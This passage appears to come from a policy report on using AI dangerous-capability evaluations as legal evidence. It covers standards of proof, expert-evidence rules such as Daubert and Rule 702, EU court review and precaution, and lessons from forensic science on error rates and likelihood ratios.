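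This objection is strongest for CAISI, whose agreements cover many unreleased models. It is weaker for AISI, which has already lost access even though it had threatened no one. But a British law might not have prevented that loss. The White House had asked for the delay, so the developers would have faced conflicting demands from two governments. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee acknowledges that companies in the United States and China develop most of the leading models, outside UK jurisdiction. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but that would give AISI little power over a model offered only to American organisations, as Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 was.

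Legal powers would make an institute less dependent on developers, but also more useful to politicians who wanted to favour or punish a company. Officials at CAISI, which the US government has renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). That raised concerns about the centre's independence, which would be much greater if it could fine anyone.

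British politicians disagree about how far to regulate AI. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights wants a new oversight body "with teeth" to regulate the whole AI supply chain, according to Woollacott's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri would rather AISI helped set standards for private testing firms, which Britain's national accreditation service could then certify. In a September letter to the business committee's chair, the AI minister, Narayan (2026), promised only to keep "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

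The business committee lists access to models, independent verification and the power to stop a release as separate gaps, so Parliament could deal with them separately. Parliament could give AISI a right to test models and a duty to refer serious results to another body, which would decide whether to act. This seems better than making AISI the enforcer, because it would secure access to models sold in Britain without making the scientists defend a fine that depended on their own test. Developers would still have a reason to be guarded with AISI, because they would know it might refer a bad result.

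Parliament would also have to decide which results AISI must refer. If the duty covered every successful attack, the enforcer would receive many results like Kimi K3's one success in ten and would need its own specialists to sort them. If it covered only results that suggested a serious risk to the public, AISI's scientists would have to make part of the legal judgement.

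## Standards of proof and rules on expert evidence

A test report can be strong enough to start an investigation but too weak to support a fine. The standard of proof is how convincing the evidence must be before a decision-maker may treat a fact as established, and it generally rises with the seriousness of the action the authority wants to take. Courts also have admissibility rules, which determine whether they may consider a piece of evidence at all. These rules matter a great deal at trial, but hardly matter when an official is deciding whether to send a first request for documents.

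In the earlier example, a developer's model failed ten times to carry out an attack, and the developer wrote that it "cannot" do so. An outside evaluator then recorded three successes in 20 attempts. The evaluator's report would help an enforcer more at some steps than at others.

| Step | What the authority generally has to show | What three successes in 20 would contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Opening an inquiry | Very little: a US agency needs only a suspicion, and the EU's Scientific Panel needs "reason to suspect" a risk before it sends an alert | Probably enough |
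| Interim measures | US federal courts: likely success at trial, and likely irreparable harm without an order. EU: a breach at first sight, and an urgent risk of serious damage | Some evidence of a risk, but not of a breach |
| Administrative fine | EU: a breach that the company committed intentionally or negligently | Evidence that the developer underestimated its model, but not that it was careless |
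| Civil judgment | US and UK: that each legal element is more likely than not | Proof that "cannot" was false; the other elements need other evidence |
| Criminal conviction | US and UK: each element of the crime beyond reasonable doubt | Proof that the model succeeded, but almost no evidence of what anyone at the company knew or intended |

American agencies may not need even a suspicion of wrongdoing to investigate. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court held that an agency can do so "even just because it wants assurance" that nobody is breaking the law.

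The civil standard is also easier to meet than a scientist might expect. Suppose again that a law required safeguards for any model that succeeds in more than 10% of simulated attacks. A researcher would not treat three successes in 20 as establishing a higher rate, because a model at exactly 10% could easily do that well by chance. But a civil court has to decide which side is more likely to be right. If it starts by treating every success rate as equally likely, after k successes in n attempts the rate follows a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k + 1. Three successes in 20 give an 85% probability that the true rate is above 10%. Adding the developer's ten failures, assuming both tests used the same conditions, lowers it to 62%. Both figures would satisfy the civil standard but fall far short of the criminal one.

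Judges rarely calculate like this, and the answer depends on the starting assumption. A court with good reason to expect a weak model would arrive at a lower figure. The example still shows why an official should not discard a result just because a statistician called it "not significant".

British civil courts apply the same standard, which they call the balance of probabilities. In *Re B* (2008), the House of Lords held that the standard does not rise for more serious allegations, although a judge can consider how unlikely the alleged event was to begin with. An expert witness in an English civil case owes a duty to the court that overrides any duty to the party paying them.

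The state laws on frontier AI provide for civil penalties, so a criminal case would probably rest on a general offence such as fraud. Prosecutors would then need evidence about people as well as models. In a memo on 3 December 2026, the US attorney general told federal prosecutors to consider whether a company's records are enough to reliably reconstruct what its AI system did, along with the instructions, warnings and decisions of the people around it. Robinson (2026) reports in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* that the memo creates no new duty to keep records. A company that stores none of its prompts and outputs may still have to justify that choice to a prosecutor.

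### How US courts screen experts

The modern American rules on experts come from a case about a drug for morning sickness. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), two families claimed that the drug had caused their children's birth defects. Their experts relied on animal studies, the drug's chemical structure and a new analysis of earlier studies of patients. The lower courts excluded this evidence because scientists did not generally accept the methods. The Supreme Court held that the Federal Rules of Evidence had replaced general acceptance as the sole test, and told trial judges to check for themselves that an expert's method is reliable and relevant. It suggested several things to consider:

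- whether anyone can test the method, and has done so;
- whether other specialists have reviewed it, usually through publication;
- its known or potential error rate;
- whether standards control how people use it;
- whether the relevant specialists generally accept it.

The list is a guide, so a method can fail on one point and still be admissible. The judge examines the method, and the jury (or the judge, if there is no jury) decides whether to believe the conclusion.

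*Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) extended the judge's role in screening evidence to experts who rely on experience. After a tyre blew out on a minivan, an engineer was prepared to testify that a defect was responsible, based mainly on looking at and feeling the tyre. The Supreme Court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude this opinion. It accepted that experience can be a sound basis for testimony, but expected experts to be as rigorous in court as in their ordinary work. Someone who has red-teamed a model by hand could therefore testify about its dangers, but would have to explain how their observations led to their conclusion and whether other testers reason the same way.

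Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence now contains the main requirements for expert testimony. The testimony must help the court, rest on sufficient facts or data, and come from reliable principles and methods that the expert has applied reliably to the case. An amendment in December 2023 made explicit that the party offering the expert must show that each requirement is more likely than not met. Furman (2026), the judge who chairs the committee responsible for these rules, explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that many courts had been treating the requirements as questions of weight, letting the jury hear the expert and decide how much the flaws mattered.

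If a developer objects that an evaluator used poor tools or too few attempts, the enforcer must now persuade the judge that the data were sufficient to support the expert's opinion before the jury can hear it. Three successes in 20 attempts would be enough to support an opinion that the model can carry out the attack, but an expert who said it succeeds 15% of the time would need to state the uncertainty clearly.

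### A dangerous-capability test under Daubert

Evaluations that report a success do well on testability because anyone with the same model, network and tools can repeat the attack. GPT-6.2 Astra's result on Zero Energy already includes repetition, with 12 successes in 12 attempts. A claim that a model lacks an ability is harder to test because better elicitation might still reveal the ability.

A developer's expert also needs the materials to repeat the test. In federal court, an expert witness must normally hand over all the data they considered in forming an opinion. An institute that keeps its test questions secret might have to choose between disclosing them and staying out of the case. A judge can reduce the harm from disclosure by restricting who may see the questions. CAISI's written report might also be admissible without its author testifying, under an exception for factual findings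 from legally authorised government investigations. But the developer could dispute whether a voluntary test counts as such an investigation, or argue that a report labelled "preliminary" is untrustworthy.

The record on peer review is mixed. Developers and government institutes usually publish their own results, and outsiders often can't examine the tasks. The statistical methods have a stronger record. The formula for ruling out a success rate after a run of failures is standard, and Bukkapatnam and Karuturi presented their extension of it at a leading machine-learning conference. The peer-review record alone is unlikely to decide a case, since publication is useful but not essential under *Daubert*.

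Evaluations are weakest on error rates. An evaluator can calculate how much a score might vary by chance, but courts use "error rate" to mean how often a method gives the wrong answer when the truth is known. For a dangerous-capability test, that is how often it misses an ability the model has or reports one the model lacks. Kaur found that developers almost never publish the miss rate. Suppose an evaluator ran its test on ten models known to have the ability and detected it in nine. The estimated miss rate would be 10%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.3% to 45%. Even an estimate this imprecise would give a judge more information than most current reports do.

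False positives are less of a problem in a simulated break-in, because an expert can read the log and confirm that the model reached its target. They are more likely on a question-and-answer test, where the model may have already seen the answers or the grader may have marked a wrong answer as right.

Standards for running and reporting evaluations, such as the STREAM checklist, are recent and mostly voluntary. An evaluator who followed one and fixed the number of attempts beforehand could answer this part of the inquiry well. If the evaluator instead kept changing the prompts until something worked, they could still prove that the attack is possible, but would struggle to defend a claim about how often it works.

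General acceptance depends on the expert's conclusion. Few specialists would dispute that a successful attack on a network shows that the model can break into that network. They disagree about how much a simulated attack shows about the model's ability to break into a defended company's network, and about how many failed attacks are needed to show that a model is safe.

A judge can exclude an expert's opinion if it goes too far beyond the test results behind it, even if the test was well run. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), an electrician with lung cancer relied partly on studies in which researchers had injected infant mice with huge doses of industrial chemicals. The Supreme Court upheld the exclusion of his experts' testimony because the gap between the data and their opinion was too great. An expert who predicted a billion dollars of damage directly from a test on a simulated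 network of 20 machines would invite the same objection.

The timing of a test also matters. When the *Daubert* case returned to the Ninth Circuit appeals court in 1995, the judges gave weight to whether experts had done their research independently of the lawsuit. Developers and institutes run most capability tests before anyone considers suing, which makes it hard to argue that they designed the tests to win a case. That argument is easier to make against a test that an enforcer commissions for trial.

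These rules also apply to the developer's experts. If the developer offered its ten failed attempts as proof that the model lacks the ability, it would have to defend its tools and explain why ten attempts were enough. It could more easily use the same attempts to show what its staff believed when they wrote "cannot", because good faith doesn't depend on whether the test was reliable.

Federal rules of evidence do not govern state courts, so most state cases would follow different rules. The three states with frontier AI laws have all kept some form of the older general-acceptance test for new scientific methods. New York and Illinois follow *Frye*, the 1923 decision that *Daubert* displaced in federal courts. California has its own version, the *Kelly* test, and its Supreme Court added in *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012) that judges should exclude speculative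 expert opinions. An evaluator preparing for one of these courts would therefore gain more from showing that other specialists use the method than from developing a novel statistical model, however good. A log of a successful attack may avoid much of the argument over methods, since the expert would mostly be explaining what happened.

### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 applies to expert testimony, but it does not clearly apply when someone with no expertise presents an AI system's output. The law professor Jeffrey Bellin points out that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the culprit (summary reproduced in Legal Theory Blog, *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem*, 2026).

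The federal rules committee proposed Rule 707 to close this gap. The version it released for comment in August 2025 would have applied Rule 702's reliability requirements to "machine-generated" evidence that a party offers without an expert. Furman reports that the comments were mixed. Some commenters thought it was too early for a rule, while others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, thought the problem was already occurring in criminal cases. Most thought "machine-generated" was too broad.

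In May 2026 the committee decided not to recommend the rule for now. It prepared a revised draft that would cover only "artificial intelligence". An expert would have to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, though a court could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. The party offering the evidence would also have to give its opponent reasonable notice.

As of early December 2026, proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 is only a draft, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. The U.S. Courts' *Request for Comments on Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules and Forms* (2026), which opened the latest round of public comment in August, omitted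 the rule. When the committee met again on 15 October, it opened with a panel on deepfakes, according to *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026).

The rule's failure would make little difference to most evidence about dangerous capabilities. When a model attacks a simulated network, the log records what the model did, and nobody is offering the model's opinion as expertise. The rule would matter more where one AI system marks another's answers, as often happens in large tests. If an investigator only read out the marks, the court would have no expert to question about the marking system's error rate. But an enforcer would be unwise to do this under any rule, because it would also need an expert to explain what the marks mean.

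### When a US agency makes the decision

A federal agency that decides a case itself can use evidence that a court would exclude. If the company appeals, the judges usually check whether "substantial evidence" supports the agency's findings of fact. Despite its name, this standard is low. It requires more than a scintilla of evidence, and enough that "a reasonable mind might accept" it as adequate. In drug law the same phrase has a different and stricter meaning. Judges have to consider the whole record, including evidence against the agency, but they don't decide the facts afresh. The agency itself must normally find that a breach is more likely than not, as the Supreme Court held in *Steadman v. SEC* (1981).

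The Supreme Court's *Biestek v. Berryhill* (2019) shows how far this can help an agency whose expert won't share the data. Michael Biestek, a former construction worker, applied for disability benefits. A job-market expert testified that 240,000 bench-assembler jobs and 120,000 sorter jobs existed for people with his limitations. The figures came partly from private surveys, which the expert refused to give Biestek's lawyer because they were in confidential client files. The agency's judge accepted the testimony and denied benefits for about three and a half years of the period Biestek had claimed.

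Biestek wanted a rule that an expert's testimony can never be substantial evidence if the expert refuses to produce the underlying data. The Supreme Court rejected this by six votes to three. It reasoned that a reasonable person could believe a well-qualified expert who describes a widely accepted method, answers every question well and has a good reason for keeping the data private. If the testimony was already doubtful, the refusal could count decisively against it. The majority also thought that producing the data would be best practice.

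The Supreme Court did not decide whether the evidence against Biestek was good enough, because his lawyers had asked only about the general rule. *Court rejects per se rule on cross-examination in Social Security disability cases* (Super, 2019) reports that Justice Neil Gorsuch would have decided that question in Biestek's favour, because the testimony mostly stated conclusions without supporting them and nothing justified withholding the data.

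An evaluator that keeps its test questions secret resembles the expert in the majority's example. It has a good reason for secrecy, and it can still disclose the number of attempts, the tools and the conditions. But *Biestek* concerned an informal benefits hearing, and a court might expect more openness before letting an agency impose a costly order on a developer. The decision also does not help California's attorney general, who must prove a case in court and receives no deference as a fact-finder.

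Federal agencies may also have to go to court more often. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the securities regulator could not impose civil penalties for fraud in its own hearings, because the defendant had a right to a jury. An agency that wanted to penalise a developer for deceptive safety claims could face the same objection. However, Congress has exempted export controls from most ordinary court review, which helps explain how the government could restrict Mythos so quickly.

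### Predictions, and the meaning of the law

Officials sometimes need to predict what a model will do after release, and American courts are especially reluctant to overturn a specialist agency's predictions. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that the permanent storage of nuclear waste would have no significant effect on the environment. Nobody could know this, since no permanent store existed. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the assumption, saying that judges should generally be "at their most deferential" when an agency makes predictions within its expertise "at the frontiers of science".

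The commission had earned some of that deference. It had openly discussed the uncertainty, used the assumption for a limited purpose and offset it with a pessimistic assumption about how much radioactive gas would escape before the waste was sealed in. It also employed nuclear specialists. A consumer regulator with no machine-learning staff would have a weaker claim to deference if it predicted that a model would cause a cyber disaster, unless it could show that it had understood and tested its advisers' reasoning.

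For 40 years, under the *Chevron* doctrine, federal courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) and told judges to interpret the law themselves. It left in place deferential review of an agency's findings of fact and policy choices, and in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) it again told judges to defer substantially to an agency's factual and predictive judgements. Congress can also still give an agency discretion, for example by telling it to set "appropriate" limits. Judges then check that the agency stays within its authority and reasons properly.

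Suppose Congress let an agency restrict models that pose an "unreasonable cyber risk". Courts would defer to the agency's finding that a model can break into defended networks, but not to its view that the law covers models used only by a developer's own staff, unless Congress had given it the power to settle that question. A technical finding is therefore less likely to be overturned on appeal than the legal finding built on it. An agency should separate the two in its written decision so that a mistake about the law doesn't make the court doubt the science. *Loper Bright* interprets a federal statute, so states can follow their own approach.

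### How EU courts review technical decisions

EU courts have no equivalent of *Daubert*. They can consider almost any evidence and decide how reliable it is, so a developer's lawyers would challenge a test's reliability when the court reviews the European Commission's decision, instead of trying to have the test excluded.

The main precedent on complex assessments is *Commission v Tetra Laval* (2005). Tetra Laval, which dominated the market for drinks cartons, wanted to buy a company that made machines for producing plastic bottles. The Commission blocked the purchase because it predicted that Tetra would use its power over carton customers to win bottle business. A lower court annulled the decision, and the Court of Justice dismissed the Commission's appeal. The Court of Justice accepted that the Commission has some discretion in economic matters, but required judges to check that the evidence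 is "factually accurate, reliable and consistent", includes all the information needed to assess a complex situation, and can support the conclusion. The EU's General Court applied the same approach to complex technical questions in its 2007 judgment on Microsoft.

If the Commission relied on the three successes in 20, a court could check the logs to confirm they were genuine. It would also expect the Commission to address the developer's ten failures, because leaving them out would make the evidence incomplete. The last check, whether the evidence supports the conclusion, would probably be the hardest to pass. The result supports a finding that the model can attack a small undefended network, but the Commission would need further evidence to conclude that the model threatened the EU market.

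In *Tetra Laval*, the Court of Justice also thought that the quality of the evidence was especially important when the Commission was predicting events through a long chain of cause and effect. But in *Commission v CK Telecoms* (2023), another merger case, it held that the Commission has to show only that its prediction is more likely than not. The Commission faces a stricter test when it fines companies under competition law, where any remaining doubt about a breach counts in the company's favour. The EU courts will probably treat fines under the AI Act similarly, although they have not yet had a case.

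*Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002) deals with decisions that can't wait for conclusive evidence. Farmers had been adding the antibiotic virginiamycin to feed to make animals grow faster. Some scientists feared that this would produce resistant bacteria that could spread to people. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition concluded that the drug posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, which had already banned it. The Council, which represents the member states, withdrew the drug's authorisation anyway. Pfizer, the manufacturer, challenged the ban and lost.

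The court held that public authorities can take precautions against a risk that scientists have not fully demonstrated, provided that the data available at the time adequately support it, but not against a purely hypothetical risk. Scientists assess the danger, and the politically accountable institution decides how much risk the public should accept. The institution may reject its scientific advisers' conclusion, but it must give reasons at a scientific level "at least commensurate" with that of the advice. The Council could meet this requirement partly because it accepted much of the committee's evidence and drew a different conclusion from it.

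The Commission might face the same problem if its Scientific Panel advised that a model posed no systemic risk. To restrict the model anyway, officials would have to explain, for example, that the panel had relied on tests that did too little to draw out the model's abilities, and that a later test with better tools had produced several successes. Citing the need for caution would not be enough. A lawyer could draft the explanation only with help from someone able to judge the tests.

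### Precaution and weak evidence

The case for acting on weak evaluations rests on the size of the possible harm. Suppose officials think releasing a model has a 2% chance of causing $10 billion in damage. The expected loss is $200 million, so a delay that cost the developer $50 million would be worth ordering, even though the disaster probably won't happen. Waiting until a disaster was more likely than not would be reckless. Evaluations also tend to underestimate what models can do, which is another reason not to be reassured by weak evidence of danger.

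Judges may overturn a decision that its author can't explain. An American court can generally uphold an agency's decision only on the reasons the agency gave at the time, a principle from *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), so government lawyers can't defend the decision later with new reasons. EU institutions also have to state their reasons in the decision. An official who restricted a model because a specialist had called the results "concerning" would struggle to defend the decision under either system.

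A 2% risk can satisfy a standard of "more likely than not" if the law requires proof of a serious risk instead of proof that harm will follow. In a 1980 case about benzene, a chemical that can cause leukaemia, the US Supreme Court struck down a strict new limit on workers' exposure. According to the leading opinion, the workplace safety agency had failed to show that the existing limit more likely than not left a significant risk. Under that opinion, the agency did not have to prove that particular workers would fall ill, and it could make cautious assumptions as long as reputable science supported them.

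The precautionary principle is a good reason for a temporary restriction under a law that deals with risk, such as the AI Act's rules on systemic risk, but not for a fine, which punishes something a company has already done. It is also little help to an enforcer under California's law, which mainly regulates the developer's conduct. The EU courts have developed the principle mainly in cases about health and the environment, so the Commission would have to persuade them that it extends to a cyber risk.

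Nobody can derive the calculation's 2% from three successes in 20 attempts, because it depends on how many attackers would use the model, how well their targets are defended and how much damage a break-in would do. An official can use rough estimates for these, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission did, but has to identify them as estimates and give a reason for each. The official should also count the harm to hospitals or banks that a restriction would stop from using the model to find flaws in their own systems.

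If officials must explain their decisions, a developer could benefit from withholding the information they need to do so. The rules already reduce that advantage, because the Commission can fine a developer for refusing a request and a decision can give the refusal as one of its reasons. An official could write that the model had succeeded in three of 20 attempts on an undefended network, that this result was consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 3% to 38%, and that the developer had refused to provide its logs. The decision could then restrict the model for 60 days while evaluators ran 200 more attempts. Those attempts would cost about $34,000 at the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy, so a court could reasonably ask why an official who kept renewing the restriction had not paid for them.

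## Forensic science: stating how strong the evidence is

In *Daubert* (1993), the US Supreme Court told judges to consider how often an expert's method gives the wrong answer. Hardly anyone had measured this for fingerprints, bullets or hairs, though examiners had testified about them for decades based on training and experience. *Forensic Comparison and Matching of Fingerprints* recounts that some examiners claimed fingerprint identification was "infallible" or had a "zero error rate". Forensic scientists have since had to measure their mistakes and work out how to tell lay people how strong the evidence is, and AI evaluators who report to enforcers have to do the same.

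### Certainty without error rates

DNA analysis exposed how forensic experts had overstated their evidence. Early DNA methods were unreliable too, and a New York court refused to admit DNA evidence in 1989, but scientists responded by developing methods with precise rules. Lawyers could then use DNA to check older convictions. By 2016 it had exonerated 342 people, according to PCAST's *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), a report by President Obama's science advisers. In many of those cases, experts had wrongly told juries that similar hairs, bullets, bite marks or shoe prints tied the defendant to the crime with high certainty.

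The National Academy of Sciences' *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States* (2009), a review ordered by Congress, had already found that many forensic disciplines had no well-defined way to determine error rates and no research on how common the compared features were. *How trial judges should think about forensic science evidence* quotes the review's conclusion that "little rigorous systematic research" had tested the basic premises of many methods.

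The FBI's work on hair shows how far testimony could depart from the evidence. Examiners compared hairs under a microscope and told juries whether a hair from the crime scene looked like the defendant's. In 2002 FBI scientists used DNA to check 80 earlier cases in which examiners had found two hairs indistinguishable. In nine of them (11%), the hairs came from different people. A microscopic match was therefore some evidence that two hairs came from the same person, but far from proof.

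The FBI later reviewed its examiners' testimony. By March 2015 it had looked at 268 trials in which hair testimony helped the prosecution, and found erroneous statements in 257 (96%), according to NACDL's *FBI Testimony on Microscopic Hair Analysis Contained Errors in at least 90%* (2015), a joint release from the FBI, the Justice Department and two defence groups. 26 of the 28 examiners had made such errors in testimony or laboratory reports. At least 35 of the defendants had been sentenced to death, and the review found errors in 33 of those cases.

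The 96% figure counts overstatements, not false matches, and many of the hairs may have come from the defendants. According to Wisconsin Watch's *Hair analysis* (2017), some examiners stated or implied that a hair could only have come from one person, while others gave a match a statistical weight that the science could not support. An AI evaluator could likewise overstate the result of a sound test, for example by telling an enforcer that a model that broke into a simulated network "would" break into a bank.

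PCAST distinguished two kinds of validity that a court needs to know about. A method has foundational validity if studies show that it is repeatable, reproducible and accurate, at measured levels that suit its intended use. It has validity as applied if the examiner can use it reliably, did so in the case at hand, and claims no more for the result than the studies support. An examiner's care can't make up for a method's lack of foundational validity. PCAST also did not accept experience, certification or agreement among practitioners as a substitute for measured error rates.

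| Method | PCAST's conclusion on foundational validity in 2016 |
|---|---|
| DNA from one person or a simple mixture of two | Established |
| DNA from complex mixtures | Established for some software, with three people and a minor contributor who supplied at least 20% of the DNA |
| Fingerprints | Established, but with more false matches than jurors would probably expect |
| Firearms | Not yet established: only one well-designed study, with a false-match rate of about 1 in 66 |
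| Matching a shoe print to one particular shoe | Not established: no suitable studies |
| Bite marks | Far from established, and unlikely to be |

According to NAAG, the association of state attorneys general, PCAST advised prosecutors to stop offering evidence from the methods that failed and federal judges to stop admitting it. The Justice Department declined to follow that advice.

### Testing examiners on prints of known origin

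Fingerprint comparison depends on an examiner's judgement, which nobody can break into steps and check one at a time. The US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) therefore relied on black-box studies, in which examiners compare samples whose true origin only the researchers know, and the researchers count the mistakes.

Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues reported the first large study of this kind in *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (2011). They recruited 169 examiners, mostly volunteers, with a median of ten years' experience, and gave each about 100 pairs of prints from a pool of 744. Each pair consisted of a latent print (the kind people leave by accident) and a clearer print taken under controlled conditions. In 520 pairs, both prints came from the same finger. The other 224 came from different fingers, and the researchers made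 these difficult by searching an FBI database of more than 58 million people for similar prints. The examiners first decided whether the latent print was good enough to use, then chose between "same source", "different source" and "inconclusive".

In 4,083 comparisons of prints from different fingers, the examiners declared six false matches, a rate of 0.1%. Five examiners made these errors, and no two made the same one, so a second examiner who did not know the first one's answer would probably have caught them. Missed matches were far more common, partly because examiners consider a false match the more serious error. The examiners wrongly excluded 7.5% of the true matches, and 85% of the examiners made this mistake at least once.

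The participants knew they were taking a test, which may have made them more careful. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues retested 72 of them about seven months later (*Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, 2012). The examiners repeated 89.1% of their "same source" decisions, and most of the changed answers became "inconclusive".

The measured error rate depends heavily on how inconclusive answers are counted. Ulery and colleagues kept them in the total but did not treat them as errors, which gives a false-match rate of 1 in 680. PCAST left them out and calculated 1 in 604, with an upper confidence bound of 1 in 306. The difference between the two figures implies that examiners answered "inconclusive" about 460 times when the prints came from different fingers. Counting all of those answers as mistakes would raise the error rate to about 11%.

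An inconclusive answer is often right, because a smudged print may not contain enough information to decide. But an examiner could get a perfect score by answering "inconclusive" to every hard comparison, and that score would be a poor guide to their accuracy in real cases where they were more willing to reach a conclusion. Individual examiners in the study reached a conclusion on between 7% and 96% of the pairs from different fingers. Examiners may also skip test items, and *Hierarchical Bayesian non-response models for error rates in forensic black-box studies* presents models intended to correct for the missing answers. A reader therefore needs the number of inconclusive and missing answers as well as the error rate.

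The same goes for AI evaluations. "Cannot rule out", OpenAI's first description of Astra's cyber ability, is close to an inconclusive answer. A developer that used the phrase for every borderline model would never be wrong, but that would not be evidence that its tests worked.

### What a warning is worth

Error rates can show how much a result should change someone's mind. The usual tool is the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the evidence would be under two competing explanations:

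likelihood ratio = P(evidence if the first explanation is true) / P(evidence if the second is true)

Suppose a test flags 90% of dangerous models and 5% of safe ones. A dangerous model is then 18 times as likely to be flagged as a safe one (0.90 / 0.05). The odds that a flagged model is dangerous also depend on how common dangerous models are among those tested, so a flagged model is not necessarily 18 times as likely to be dangerous as safe.

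Suppose that 10% of models are dangerous. Out of 1,000 models, 100 are dangerous and the test flags 90 of them. It also flags 45 of the 900 safe ones, so two thirds of the 135 flagged models are dangerous. The calculation is quicker with odds, because the odds that a model is dangerous start at 1 to 9, and multiplying by 18 gives 2 to 1.

If a test flags only 5% of safe models, many people would conclude that a flagged model has a 95% chance of being dangerous. This is the prosecutor's fallacy, which confuses the chance that a safe model is flagged with the chance that a flagged model is safe. The 95% figure would be about right if half of all models were dangerous. If only 1% were, a flagged model would have about a 15% chance of being dangerous.

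A developer's lawyer might make the opposite mistake by arguing that the flag is worthless because 45 safe models were flagged too. *Lay understanding of forensic statistics* (Thompson and Newman, 2015) calls this the defense attorney's fallacy. But the flag raised the probability that the model was dangerous from 10% to 67%, which would be enough to show that it was more likely than not dangerous, though not to prove it beyond reasonable doubt.

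Many forensic scientists think an expert should report only the likelihood ratio and leave the starting odds to the court, which has heard the rest of the evidence. An evaluator could likewise report the ratio of 18 and let the enforcer judge how likely the model was to be dangerous before the test. But the ratio also depends on the threshold the expert chooses for declaring a match, because a lower threshold produces more true matches and more false ones. *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility* argues that examiners who change their threshold from case to case should at least disclose it.

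### The shoe prints in *R v T*

An English murder case shows the problems that can arise when experts don't disclose the ratio. A jury convicted the defendant, T, partly because marks at the crime scene resembled the soles of his Nike trainers. Without giving the ratio, the expert told the jury there was "a moderate degree of scientific support" for the view that T's shoes had made the marks.

Redmayne, Roberts and colleagues (2011), in *Forensic Science Evidence in Question*, explain the calculation behind this phrase, none of which appeared in the expert's report or testimony. About 20% of the shoes examined in the government's forensic laboratories had the same sole pattern, so the expert gave it a ratio of 1 / 0.2 = 5. About half of the relevant shoes would show similar wear, which gave a ratio of 2. Size and damage together gave another factor of 10. Multiplying these figures gave about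 100, and the laboratory's scale classed ratios from 10 to 100 as "moderate support".

Under cross-examination, the expert told the jury that Nike had distributed about 786,000 pairs with that sole over roughly a decade, 3% of them in T's size, and that shops had sold about 300 million pairs of sports shoes in seven years. These figures suggested that well under 1% of sports shoes had the pattern, rather than 20%, which made the match look much more damaging to T than the expert's own calculation did.

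The Court of Appeal allowed T's appeal in 2010. It objected that such undisclosed calculations were "contrary to principles of open justice", as quoted by the statistics blog StatsChat (2011). It also thought the data too poor for any calculation, because the laboratories' database held only 8,122 shoes, while Britons bought about 42 million pairs a year. It concluded that experts should not use likelihood ratios outside DNA and perhaps other fields with a firm statistical base. According to the case summary *T, Regina v*, a footwear expert could still say that a shoe "could have made" a mark, and sometimes go further, but should avoid the word "scientific".

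Redmayne and colleagues agreed with the court about secrecy but not about the method. A sample of 8,122 can be large enough, since opinion polls work with about 1,000 voters. Shoes taken from suspects may also be a fairer comparison than national sales, because people who leave prints at crime scenes don't buy the same shoes as everyone else. They thought the court should have asked whether the data were good enough for a conclusion as cautious as "moderate support".

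They especially criticized the phrase "could have made", which is true of any shoe that fits the mark and which jurors may take to mean "probably made". In an earlier case, jurors had convicted Barry George of murdering the television presenter Jill Dando after hearing about a speck of gunshot residue in his pocket. The residue was equally likely to be there whether or not he had fired the gun, so its likelihood ratio was 1 and it did not support either side. An expert could still have truthfully said it "could have come" from the shooting.

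The court had some support. The Forensic Institute's *Commentary on the case of R v T on footwear mark evidence* (2011) sides with T's experts and criticizes ratios built on poor data. The Open University says there is still no completely satisfactory way to use such reasoning outside DNA cases, though it adds that people could find the expert's mistake only because the reasoning was explicit.

A few months later, in *R v South*, the same court accepted testimony from a shoe-print expert who expressed a likelihood ratio in words. *Going South with Shoeprint Testimony* (2012) reads the decision as allowing such wording when the exact ratio is uncertain, as long as the expert doesn't call it "scientific". This seems backwards, because if the problem in *R v T* was that nobody could see the number behind the words, the remedy is to disclose the number and its weaknesses.

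British forensic policy has since moved towards the statisticians' view. The Forensic Science Regulator for England and Wales now advocates likelihood ratios (Morrison, Bali and colleagues, 2025, *What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?*). Parliament put the regulator on a statutory footing in 2021, and the regulator's code of practice took effect in October 2023. The code requires laboratories to validate their methods. A breach is not in itself an offence, but a court can take it into account when considering the evidence.

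### Putting the ratio into words

Many laboratories translate ratios into words because they expect lay people to struggle with numbers. The table shows a scale based on guidance from the European network of forensic institutes, as Morrison and colleagues present it. The last column applies the scale to the hypothetical in which 10% of models are dangerous.

| Likelihood ratio | Words | Chance that the model is dangerous, starting from 10% |
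|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 2 | No support for either explanation | 5% to 18% |
| 2 to 10 | Weak support | 18% to 53% |
| 10 to 100 | Moderate support | 53% to 92% |
| 100 to 1,000 | Moderately strong support | 92% to 99% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | Strong support | 99.1% to 99.9% |
| 10,000 to 1 million | Very strong support | 99.9% to 99.999% |
| Over 1 million | Extremely strong support | Over 99.999% |

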